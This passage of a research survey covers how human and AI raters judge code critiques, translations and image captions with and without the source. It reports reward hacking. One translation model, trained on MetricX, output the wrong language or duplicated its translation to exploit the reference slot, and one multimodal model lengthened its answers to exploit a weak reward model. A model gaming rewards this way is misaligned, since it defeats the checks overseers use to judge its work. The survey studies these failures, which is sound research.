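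But the critic also invented bugs. It raised imaginary problems and trivial complaints much more often than people did, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading them. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. The researchers could adjust this with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

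$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of places in the code that the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favor longer lists. They didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate round of training for each.

Contractors who started from the critic's comments deleted many of them and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's alone but contained fewer invented bugs. Other contractors preferred these reviews to unaided human ones 60% of the time.

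The critic was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about programming, that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the equivalent figure was 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, since the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. Still, a fair number of the answers rated flawless in the training data contained serious errors.

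In the most direct test of rater accuracy, critiques made no significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was which without running the code. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find failing solutions that could fool people, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. It usually missed the bug too, so raters got the least help where they most needed it.

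McAleese and colleagues also examined the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it. They trained separate models only to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critic still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's score therefore isn't an upper limit on what a critic can explain, and the researchers left the question of the gap open.

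Later work at OpenAI moved from helping raters to helping programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment in practice, and describe a successor that reviews every code change at the company. They would rather miss some bugs than raise many false alarms, since programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. By their reasoning a comment is worth making when

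$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

is positive. Take some invented costs: checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. If a real bug would have cost an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would have cost only 10 minutes, the chance has to be 75%.

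According to Trębacz and colleagues, the priorities are reversed during training, when an automatic check that scores a model's code can be oversensitive because nobody has to read its comments. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This is encouraging, but people also make changes to satisfy harmless or mistaken comments, and the team warns that users may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Results also depend on the task. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found that simple forms of AI help gave people no overall advantage in judging answers outside their expertise.

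### Critics that cannot see the source

The code reviewer did much worse when it saw only the changed lines. It still found many serious problems, but it also raised many false alarms. It raised fewer when it had access to the rest of the project. The 2022 critic likewise had the whole passage, which leaves open how a critic would perform without the source.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the comparison with automated judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. All three work at the company Hosho, and no human raters took part. They expected a theory from cybernetics, the study of control systems, to predict their results, but most of its quantitative predictions failed. Of 81 specific predictions they wrote down beforehand and tested, 32 met the standard they had set. The measurements don't depend on the theory, however,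 and the main contrast between judges with and without the source held up across several datasets.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answer was that the retrieved passages didn't settle the question. In three runs, a judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it, which is understandable, since admitting ignorance is often correct. With the passages attached, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

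On 1,100 claims from 11 collections, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is

$$\frac{\text{share of faulty items flagged} + \text{share of sound items left alone}}{2}$$

Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where random guessing gives 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but scored almost no better.

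On news summaries, a judge that couldn't see the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. These figures are a little uncertain because a language model had to decide which sentence each complaint was about, but an earlier run with a stricter matching rule gave nearly the same balanced accuracy. The judge may have flagged so many sentences because its instructions asked it to look for errors and listed the kinds to expect. A human rater who only has to approve or reject a fluent summary could easily make the opposite mistake and approve faulty ones.

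A critic may not need much of the source. When judges checking answers to questions saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, they found 98% as large a share of the errors as they did with the full source, though they raised somewhat more false alarms. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, and the judge missed very few additional errors. This seems an obvious remedy for invented flaws, since a rater can look up the cited sentence in seconds.

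The judge did no better with only a correct reference summary than with neither the summary nor the article. Adding the reference summary to the article made the judge less accurate, raising the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. Good summaries of the same article differ in what they include, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from the reference as an error.

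Wrong criticisms do more harm when a model revises its work in response to them. Kumar and colleagues took 1,080 responses by two small models to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A judge criticized each response, the model that had written it revised it, and the program counted how many requirements the new version met.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterward |
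|---|---|
| (Before any revision) | 84% |
| Judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| Accurate list of the requirements not met | 90% |

The uninformed feedback led to 90 repairs and 331 new failures, while the plain instruction to revise led to 98 repairs and 56 new failures. In more than half of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a requirement that the response already met. The rest were side effects of other edits. Each repetition of the process made the results worse.

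The judge had to criticize each response without seeing the task, an extreme setup that few real systems use. In a follow-up on 300 of the responses, the judge saw the user's request without the checkable requirements, as if the developer had given them in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, while a plain instruction to revise raised it by about 6.

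The evidence is weaker for the case closest to an ordinary rater's, where the judge sees the question and the answer and lacks only the source. In that case, the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73% after the judge's criticism, but it also fell to 74% when the model was simply told to revise, so most of the loss may have come from asking for a second attempt. On arithmetic problems, simply telling the model to revise cut correct solutions from 88% to 69%, a far larger drop than the fall to 85% after criticism from a judge that hadn't seen the problem.

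None of these experiments had a person check the critiques before the revision. The contractors who deleted CriticGPT's invented bugs could recognize them because they had the code and the request. A rater without the source would have to trust the critique.

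## Translations judged by people who can and cannot read the original

Readers can check different things about a translation depending on which languages they know. Someone who knows only the language of the translation can judge its fluency (how natural it sounds) but not its adequacy (whether it conveys the meaning of the original). A doctor who writes instructions in English and uses Google Translate to put them into Chinese for a patient knows what the text should mean but can't read the result. Only someone who reads both languages can compare the two texts, so researchers can give the same translation to different raters to see how being able to read the original affects their judgments.

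### Scores, references and marked errors

The simplest way to rate a translation is to give it a single score, often from 0 to 100. This is quick, but a score of 70 doesn't show what the rater objected to or whether they noticed the worst error.

Raters who don't know the source language can compare the output with a reference, which is another translation of the same text, usually by a person. However, a correct translation may look wrong to them if its wording differs from the reference.

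The most detailed method is to mark every error, as in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), where raters highlight each one, name its type and rate its severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation, 0 for a matter of pure taste and 25 for a passage too garbled to contain separate errors. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", is major. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, usually a sentence, so scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25.

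Suppose the original is "Take one tablet twice a day with food", and the translation changes "twice" to "once", uses a stiff word for "tablet" and ends with the wrong punctuation mark. One rater marks all three errors, for a score of 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. Another marks only the dose and gives 5. A third misses the dose and gives 1.1. The average, about 4.1, doesn't show that one of the three raters missed the error that could hurt someone. The weights don't measure harm either, since five stiff words add as many points as one wrong dose. Freitag and colleagues chose 5 points for a major error because, of the weights they tried, it best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems.

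### Professionals and crowd workers

WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a contest between translation systems and for years relied partly on crowd workers to judge them. Freitag and colleagues tested those judgments on news articles from the 2020 contest, using 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. They compared ten translations for each language pair, including three by people for German and two for English.

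Six professional translators per language pair marked errors with the whole article in view, without knowing who or what had produced each translation. Every segment had three raters. A separate group of professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6, and so did crowd workers, with one rating per segment. The table shows where the human translations ranked.

| Human translation | WMT's raters | Crowd, 0–6 score | Professionals, 0–6 score | Professionals marking errors |
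|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, free paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The gap was wide when they marked errors, with 3.4 and 3.6 error points per segment for the two human translations from Chinese and 5.0 for the best machine translation. WMT's ranking for Chinese correlated negatively with the professionals'. But WMT's raters for Chinese were crowd workers who saw a reference translation instead of the source, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the raters and how much from what they saw.

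It is fairer to compare the crowd with the professionals who also used the 0–6 scale. On Chinese, the crowd's averages for all ten translations lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so close together that they barely ranked the translations. On German, the crowd agreed with the professionals about the two best translations but rated the free paraphrase below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers favor literal translations that are easy to rate. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same preference among crowd workers rating translations from the 2022 contest. Some raters of summaries similarly preferred copied sentences, and in hurried raters the two preferences may have the same cause.

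The professionals were less consistent than their rankings suggest. The two groups largely agreed about which systems were better, but their correlation on single segments (Kendall's tau) was only about 0.5. Ignoring ties, that means they ordered about three in four pairs the same way. On Chinese, the harshest of the six who marked errors deducted 1.8 times as many points as the most lenient. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese. More crowd ratings would not remove the crowd's shared preference for literal wording.

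### Bilingual raters in 2025 and 2026

2022 was the last year WMT used raters who saw only a reference translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 bilingual raters judged translations in 16 language pairs. They used MQM for two pairs and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the rest. In ESA, raters mark major and minor errors without naming their type, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible.

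The correlation between raters' scores ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, where the raters were professional translators or linguists. Low correlations don't necessarily mean the raters were careless, because translations of similar quality are harder to rank. The Chinese systems' average scores all fell between 70 and 89. In Egyptian Arabic the averages ran from 0.9 to 77.0, and many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which gave raters an obvious difference to agree on.

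Moderate agreement did not guarantee accurate marks. For Serbian the correlation was 0.57, but a translation researcher who checked the marks found that raters had passed invented words and marked correct passages as errors. Some raters had marked every word of a passage because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for this one fault ranged from 10 to 90. The researcher rated 40 documents again and also marked "rewards", passages that departed from the original's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Error marking gives no credit for these. A system from the middle of the official ranking had the most rewards, and the human translation had the second most.

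The human translations no longer ranked highest as they had in the 2020 contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and the human translation was in it for 6 of the 15 pairs that had one. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that translation is simply difficult, or that raters may prefer a certain style. The ranking sometimes depends on how the evaluation is set up. For English to Japanese, the official raters put the human translation first. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), other professional translators rated a selection from the same test set. The human translation came fifth when they saw translations one at a time and third when they saw three side by side.

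Seeing three translations at once made raters faster, at 54 seconds per passage instead of 78. It also slightly narrowed the average gap between different raters' scores, from 20 points out of 100 to 17. When raters unknowingly scored an identical translation twice, their two scores still differed by about 10 points. A strong translation on the same screen lowered the others' scores very slightly. WMT (2026) announced side-by-side rating for all systems, and Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists the results under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The references for the 2026 contest, where there were any, were machine translations that people had corrected or programs had selected, so anyone relying on a reference would be comparing one machine translation with another.

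AI can also mark possible errors before people rate a translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave raters translations in which a model had already highlighted possible errors, erring on the side of too many. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, and the quality of the ratings stayed the same. The researchers confirmed that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions uncritically, was low. The drop may overstate the time saved, because time per marked error also falls if the model's suggestions increase the number of marks.

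They also found that skipping the translations the model marked as correct would save almost another 25% of the budget. This is riskier because, although a rater with both texts can delete a false alarm, no rater would see an error the model missed in a skipped translation.

### Readers who know only one of the languages

In 2017 Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, cite the case as an example of misplaced trust in a translation, and ran a small experiment on how such trust changes. They showed 89 people in the United States five translated news passages in a row, supposedly from one system. Participants rated their trust in each translation, saw a human translation of the passage, and then rated their trust again. Only the fourth passage differed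 between groups. One group saw a good translation, another saw one that was fluent but wrong, and the third saw one that was clumsy but closer to the original.

The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. These readers had nothing to compare the translation with, so they could be expected to miss a fluent error at first. It is more worrying that their trust in the misleading passage didn't fall after they saw the correct human translation. It averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterward.

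The readers may not have noticed the contradiction, as the researchers didn't test whether they had understood the human translation. The experiment also used only one passage of each kind. The readers had a good reason to dislike the clumsy passage, since half of those who understood all the others misunderstood it. But if ratings from people like these were used to train a translation system, the system would be penalized far more for clumsiness than for error.

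Doctors who send patients home with translated instructions can't read the output. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 28 sentences from real emergency-room instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 15 of the 28 translations adequate and assessed how much harm the others could do.

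The participants first worked without help, then went through the same sentences with one of two aids. For 30 of them it was a label from a quality-estimation model, which scores a translation by comparing it with the source. The label might read, for instance, that the translation "retains most of the meaning of the source". The other 35 saw a back-translation, meaning Google's translation of the Chinese back into English. The researchers scored each physician with

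$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{28}\sum_{s=1}^{28} \pm\frac{c_s}{5}$$

where $c_s$ is the confidence on sentence $s$ and the sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. Someone who was always fully confident and right 54% of the time would score 8.

Without help, the first group scored 11.2 and the second 7.9, little better than guessing. Quality labels raised the first group's score to 19.6, while back-translation left the second group's almost unchanged at 8.6. On the dangerous sentences, the order was reversed. The table gives the share of physicians who correctly withheld a bad translation.

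| Original sentence (shortened) | Possible harm | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy; resume two drugs and take a third for a week | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | high | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | high | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | mild | 31% | 23% |

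The labels were often wrong for harmful translations. The model gave its lowest label to only two of the nine translations that could do moderate harm or worse, and it called two others fully consistent with the source. Physicians who followed the labels accepted harmful translations. A back-translation shows the content itself, so a physician can see that a dose has changed.

But some of the back-translation group's success must have come from general suspicion, because these physicians did better on bad translations and worse on good ones than those with labels. A physician who rejected every translation would catch every harmful error and still be right on 13 of the 28 sentences. Physicians can't tell from a back-translation alone whether an error was in the Chinese or arose on the way back into English. Translating back can also repair a real error, which may be why so few people caught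 the one about painkillers.

Which aid is better depends on the consequences of mistakes. The researchers deliberately chose error-prone sentences, but in an earlier study they cite, only about 8% of Google's Chinese sentences risked significant harm. In ordinary use, then, most of the translations a suspicious reader rejected would be good. That may be acceptable if a human interpreter can step in. The physicians had more confidence in the quality labels, rating them 2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.6 for back-translation, although more of the dangerous errors got through with the labels.

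### Training on a learned quality score

The model behind those labels is a learned metric, trained to predict the scores people give translations. A reward model does nearly the same job. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested both on predicting which of two translations people had rated higher. A small, older translation metric did about as well as the best reward models on German, and better on Chinese. Developers can therefore train a translation system directly on a metric, as *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) did.

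In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation into languages for which few human translations exist, so they used MetricX, a metric that can score a translation from the source alone. It predicts an MQM-style score from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). When they trained a model only to raise this score, it stopped translating into the right language.

| What the training rewarded | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens |
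|---|---|---|
| (Before this training) | 7.7% | 83 |
| The metric alone | 92.4% | 40 |
| The metric, with a language check | 4.0% | 79 |
| The metric, with a language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 |
| (Human reference translations) | 0% | 62 |

MetricX's input doesn't include the language the user asked for. When the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36, a rephrasing of the English scored −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end scored −2.05. MetricX can also take a reference translation, which developers append to the text it scores. A much smaller model learned to exploit this by writing its translation twice, which it did in 100% of cases. The metric then treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly.

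The repair has two parts. If a program detects the wrong language, the reward is −25 whatever the metric's score. Otherwise the reward is

$$r = \text{MetricX} + 20 \times \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of words in the translation that match a word in the source, and $R$ is the share of source words that have a match in the translation. Padding lowers $P$ and omission lowers $R$. If a 20-word sentence becomes 25 words, 18 of them matched, then $P$ is 0.72, $R$ is 0.9, and the bonus is 16 points. If the translation covers only half the sentence, in 10 well-matched words, the bonus drops to 13.3.

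Anyone who reads Chinese would notice at once that a text is in Korean, and the language check detects the same error. Padding and omission are visible only to someone who has both texts, and the word matching is a crude substitute for that reader.

Another learned metric, xCOMET, would not have shown that word matching was needed. It gave a slightly higher score to the model trained with only the language check than to the one trained with both the language check and word matching. Yet by a simple count of words and phrases shared with human translations, training with only the language check made the model worse, while training with both made it better. When Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade translations with human references provided, training with both raised the average grade from 57 to 67 out of 100.

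Bilingual raters judged one system trained this way, Shy-hunyuan-MT, in the 2025 WMT contest. It had learned from the scores of a larger version of xCOMET and of a language model acting as a judge. The contest's automatic ranking, which used closely related metrics, put it first in all but one language pair. The organizers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that such a ranking could favor systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations.

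Human raters put Shy-hunyuan-MT second in Czech and Russian but in a group starting at eighth place in Japanese. In Icelandic it averaged 63 points, against 78 for Gemini and 88 for the human translation. The sharpest reversal was in Egyptian Arabic, where automatic metrics ranked the system first but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, probably because it wrote standard Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues point out that metrics tend to overlook this error because the target language isn't part of their input.

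Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training may explain the gap between the two rankings. Other systems that used metrics in training or to select their output fell in a similar way. Shy-hunyuan-MT still translated well, and in 10 language pairs it was the best of the systems bound by the contest's limits on size and training data. Training on a metric can also produce gains that people confirm. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) used a quality-estimation model in place of human preferences, and the translations scored better with both human raters and automatic metrics.

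## Image captions judged by people who can and cannot see the image

A sighted person can check most short captions against the image in seconds, without knowing a second language. Blind people depend on captions the most but can't check them by looking. Captions therefore allow the same comparison as translations, between people who can access the source and people who can't. Researchers have also varied the reward model's input, training it with the image, with a written description added, or with the image removed.

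### What the picture settles

Raters who can see an image can check many of a caption's details against it. In *ZINA* (2025), annotators marked the wrong words in captions and sorted them into six categories: objects, attributes, spatial relations, numbers, named entities and text in the image. If a caption mentioned "a blue apple" and the apple was red, the annotator would mark "blue".

A picture rarely shows for certain who someone is or what they want. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares two captions of a kitten jumping at a dog. One describes the kitten as standing on its hind legs and trying to take a stick from the dog's mouth. Raters could see that the posture was wrong, but they could only guess whether the kitten wanted the stick. For a photo of a mural, the researchers preferred a caption that called the painted figure "possibly a deity or spiritual figure" to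 one that called it a woman, because the first was more informative. The first caption may also have been wrong, and the photo alone might not show the error.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a similar distinction for object hallucination, in which a caption mentions objects that the image doesn't support. The caption may contradict the image, as when it mentions a mirror on a chest that clearly has none, or it may be impossible to verify from the image, as when it mentions a laptop inside a closed bag.

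The usual measure is CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Suppose a photo shows a person, a bowl, an oven and a chair, and the caption reads "A person stirs a bowl beside the oven. A cat watches from a chair." The caption mentions five objects, one of which isn't in the photo, so CHAIR$_i$ is 20%. One of its two sentences mentions a missing object, so CHAIR$_s$ is 50%. Newer papers that still use the measure, such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), count whole captions instead of sentences, which would make CHAIR$_s$ 100% here.

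The caption "A person" would score zero, the best possible score. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. Recall is 80% for the longer caption and 20% for the shorter one. Neither number would change if the caption gave the bowl the wrong color.

### Blind readers of wrong captions

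Automatic captions were often absurd in 2016, so it was easy to observe how blind readers respond to bad ones. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) asked six blind or nearly blind Twitter users to go through 14 tweets with pictures. Four of the captions were completely wrong, and four more left out something important. The researchers warned participants that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong.

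In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to prove wrong those who say "our best days are behind us". The caption tentatively described the picture as a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but it showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant suggested that the caption would make sense if the skateboarder were an older man. She had rated her trust in captions at 50% and said she usually checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, but she would probably have retweeted this one. Another tweet linked to an article about gay people in Italy, and its caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. A participant guessed that the picture might show a gay tennis player. It showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with its arm around the other.

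The researchers then ran an online test of caption wording with 100 blind or visually impaired people and ten tweets. Some participants read captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others read captions that stressed the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Half of each kind of caption used words instead of percentages, which made no significant difference.

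| Average rating | Wording stressed being right | Wording stressed error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, caption didn't fit the tweet (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness, caption didn't fit the tweet (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Helpfulness, caption fit the tweet (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The effects are small, and the statistical tests appear to treat one person's ratings of different tweets as independent, which makes significant results easier to get. Trust in the captions as a whole averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not vary significantly with the wording.

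MacLeod and colleagues recommend the wording that stresses error because all four captions that didn't fit their tweets were at least partly wrong. But some captions that did fit were wrong too. One described two otters as "a bear", and another described pasta with pesto as "a plate of food with broccoli". Wording that stressed error made the captions that fit seem slightly more helpful. Readers who have only the tweet can catch an absurd caption, but doubt may lead them to rely even more on whether a caption sounds plausible. The software's confidence was not a safe guide either, since it identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse with 98% confidence.

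Current models make fewer absurd mistakes. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports a diary study with 551 entries by blind and low-vision people, in which descriptions of participants' photos averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. Participants often asked follow-up questions, and 34.6% of the answers to questions about text or graphics contained at least one hallucination, such as a wrong address or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. A reader who can't see the image is less likely to question a plausible dose than a skateboarder in a political tweet. Participants' trust was high, like that of the readers who kept trusting fluent but wrong translations.

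One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would not fully trust AI about medicine, but when the stakes were low, participants often blamed errors on their own camera angle or lighting. That is a reasonable guess, because bad photos do cause bad descriptions, and someone who can't see the photo can't tell whether the photo or the model was at fault.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind people verify a description by comparing several AI tools, using their other senses or asking a sighted person. The paper also tested showing users how descriptions of the same image vary. This made them 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than a single description did and lowered their trust in the descriptions. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites an earlier system, ImageExplorer,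 that let blind people explore an image by touch and also made them more skeptical. But comparing descriptions won't expose a mistake that all the models share.

### Two early training studies

In 2023, two groups used human feedback to reduce hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. The models are obsolete, but the studies are worth comparing because one gave the reward model more information, while the other asked raters to provide more information.

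For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues paid crowd workers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers. The workers saw the image and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. Their instructions included a worked example in which, at least as printed in the paper, the answer marked as better is the one described as wrong in the explanation.

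The reward model was the greater problem. It had the image, but it was built from a model of the same kind as the one in training and sometimes missed hallucinations. The model in training exploited this by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore kept the raters' choices the same but gave the reward model text to check answers against: five human-written captions of the photo or, for some questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. Fixed rules also rewarded correct choices on questions with known answers and, for most questions, penalized length.

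On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, ordinary RLHF left the smaller model's average score at 1.8 out of 6. The version with added information reached 2.1. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the captions and how much from the rules, because the new method used both.

However, the share of answers with hallucinations hardly changed, going from 67% to 68% for the smaller model and from 55% to 57% for the larger one, a difference of one or two questions. The average score could still rise because it also rewards informative answers. Better example answers, used before RLHF, had already cut the larger model's rate from 84% to 55%. One question was about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, but the motorcycle was parked and had no rider. Before RLHF, the model answered that the rider was a man. Afterward, it wrote a paragraph explaining that the image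 didn't show the rider's gender, which is safer but still wrongly assumes there was a rider.

The judge in this test was a version of GPT-4 that couldn't see images. It compared each answer with a list of objects and a human-written answer. On two models' answers, it agreed with people 94% of the time. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *RLHF-V* that the same judge was unreliable because the written information it received was incomplete, and they had people look for the hallucinations instead.

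Yu and colleagues trained their model without a reward model. Raters looked at the images and rewrote the wrong parts of about 1,400 answers, making an average of 2.65 corrections per answer. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Unlike a comparison, a correction shows which words were wrong and what they should have been. The original and corrected answers are otherwise nearly identical, so a model has fewer differences in length or style to learn from.

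They trained on the pairs with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the reward model's loss but replaces its score with $\beta$ times the log ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the starting model's. To concentrate the training on the corrected words, they calculated an answer's log probability as

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n_u + \gamma n_c}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p\right]$$

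where $n_u$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens, $p$ is the probability of each token, and $\gamma$ is 5. If 4 of an answer's 64 tokens are corrections, they get 25% of the weight instead of about 6%.

| Training and test | Who or what found the errors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, smaller model | GPT-4 without the image | 67% | 68% |
| Sun and colleagues, larger model | GPT-4 without the image | 55% | 57% |
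| Yu and colleagues, common objects | Comparison with object labels | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, errors of any kind | People with the image | 74.7% | 55.5% |

The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucination. The rows use different questions and starting points, so they don't prove that corrections work better than written descriptions. Corrections also don't account for all of the improvement in *RLHF-V*. Training only on an existing collection of human-labeled questions and answers about images lowered the rate for errors of any kind to 65.1%, half of the total drop. But it didn't reduce the share of answers with invented objects, which the full method lowered from 33.6% to 21.9% in the same test. The special weighting made little difference, since ordinary DPO lowered the rate for errors of any kind to 57.5%.

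Yu and colleagues also stopped cropping images at random during training. Cropping can cut a dog out of the picture while the caption still mentions it, which teaches the model to describe things that aren't in the image. Sun and colleagues suspected a related problem with human-written example answers. The people who write them don't know which details the model can detect in an image, so their answers may teach it to guess.

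### Raters of long captions

Captions in an older standard collection average about 10 words. Current models can write captions of hundreds of words, which raters find hard to score. Cheng and colleagues first tried scores from 1 to 5, but raters were inconsistent because most captions covered the main content. Asking raters to compare two captions worked better. On 400 comparisons, trained graduate students agreed 78% of the time, about as often as the raters of short summaries agreed with researchers. They took an average of 142 seconds per comparison. Most of their disagreements were about which parts of the image to emphasize, and looking at the image can't resolve those.

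These raters rated the best models of the time, such as GPT-4o, as good as or better than careful human describers, who sometimes overlooked details. In a smaller test in *LPOI* (2025), crowd workers chose the more accurate of two answers about an image. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.63 to 0.82.

Annotators seem to be accurate when they judge one sentence at a time. *HalDec-Bench* (2025) rechecked 539 sentences that annotators had labeled as right or wrong, and found 97% of the labels correct. This figure may be a little high, since the paper was checking its own dataset.

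Long captions take more patience to check. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, built reference captions averaging 770 words for 1,038 crowded images. Three leading models drafted and revised the captions, and people verified only those on which the models agreed. The verifiers found the drafts surprisingly good but had trouble staying vigilant. One draft described the dust behind a racing car as part of its bodywork. Another put a pig outside its pen when it was standing in the doorway. In dark or blurry areas, models filled in objects that weren't there. Wei and colleagues didn't measure how many such errors the verifiers missed. Dropping images on which the models disagreed saved labor, but people still had to find any mistakes that all three shared.

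The same project tested how often models' captions include the most important facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models in the test, got 95.7% of these facts right, but it got all of them right for only 84.5% of images. Wei and colleagues interpret the gap as a lack of consistency. Independent mistakes would also produce a gap of about this size, since an image had 3.9 such facts on average and $0.957^{3.9} \approx 0.84$. A rater can therefore read many correct statements before finding an error.

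### Reward models that ignore the image

A reward model given an image can make little use of it. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three collections of paired answers about images, then repeated the training and testing without the images.

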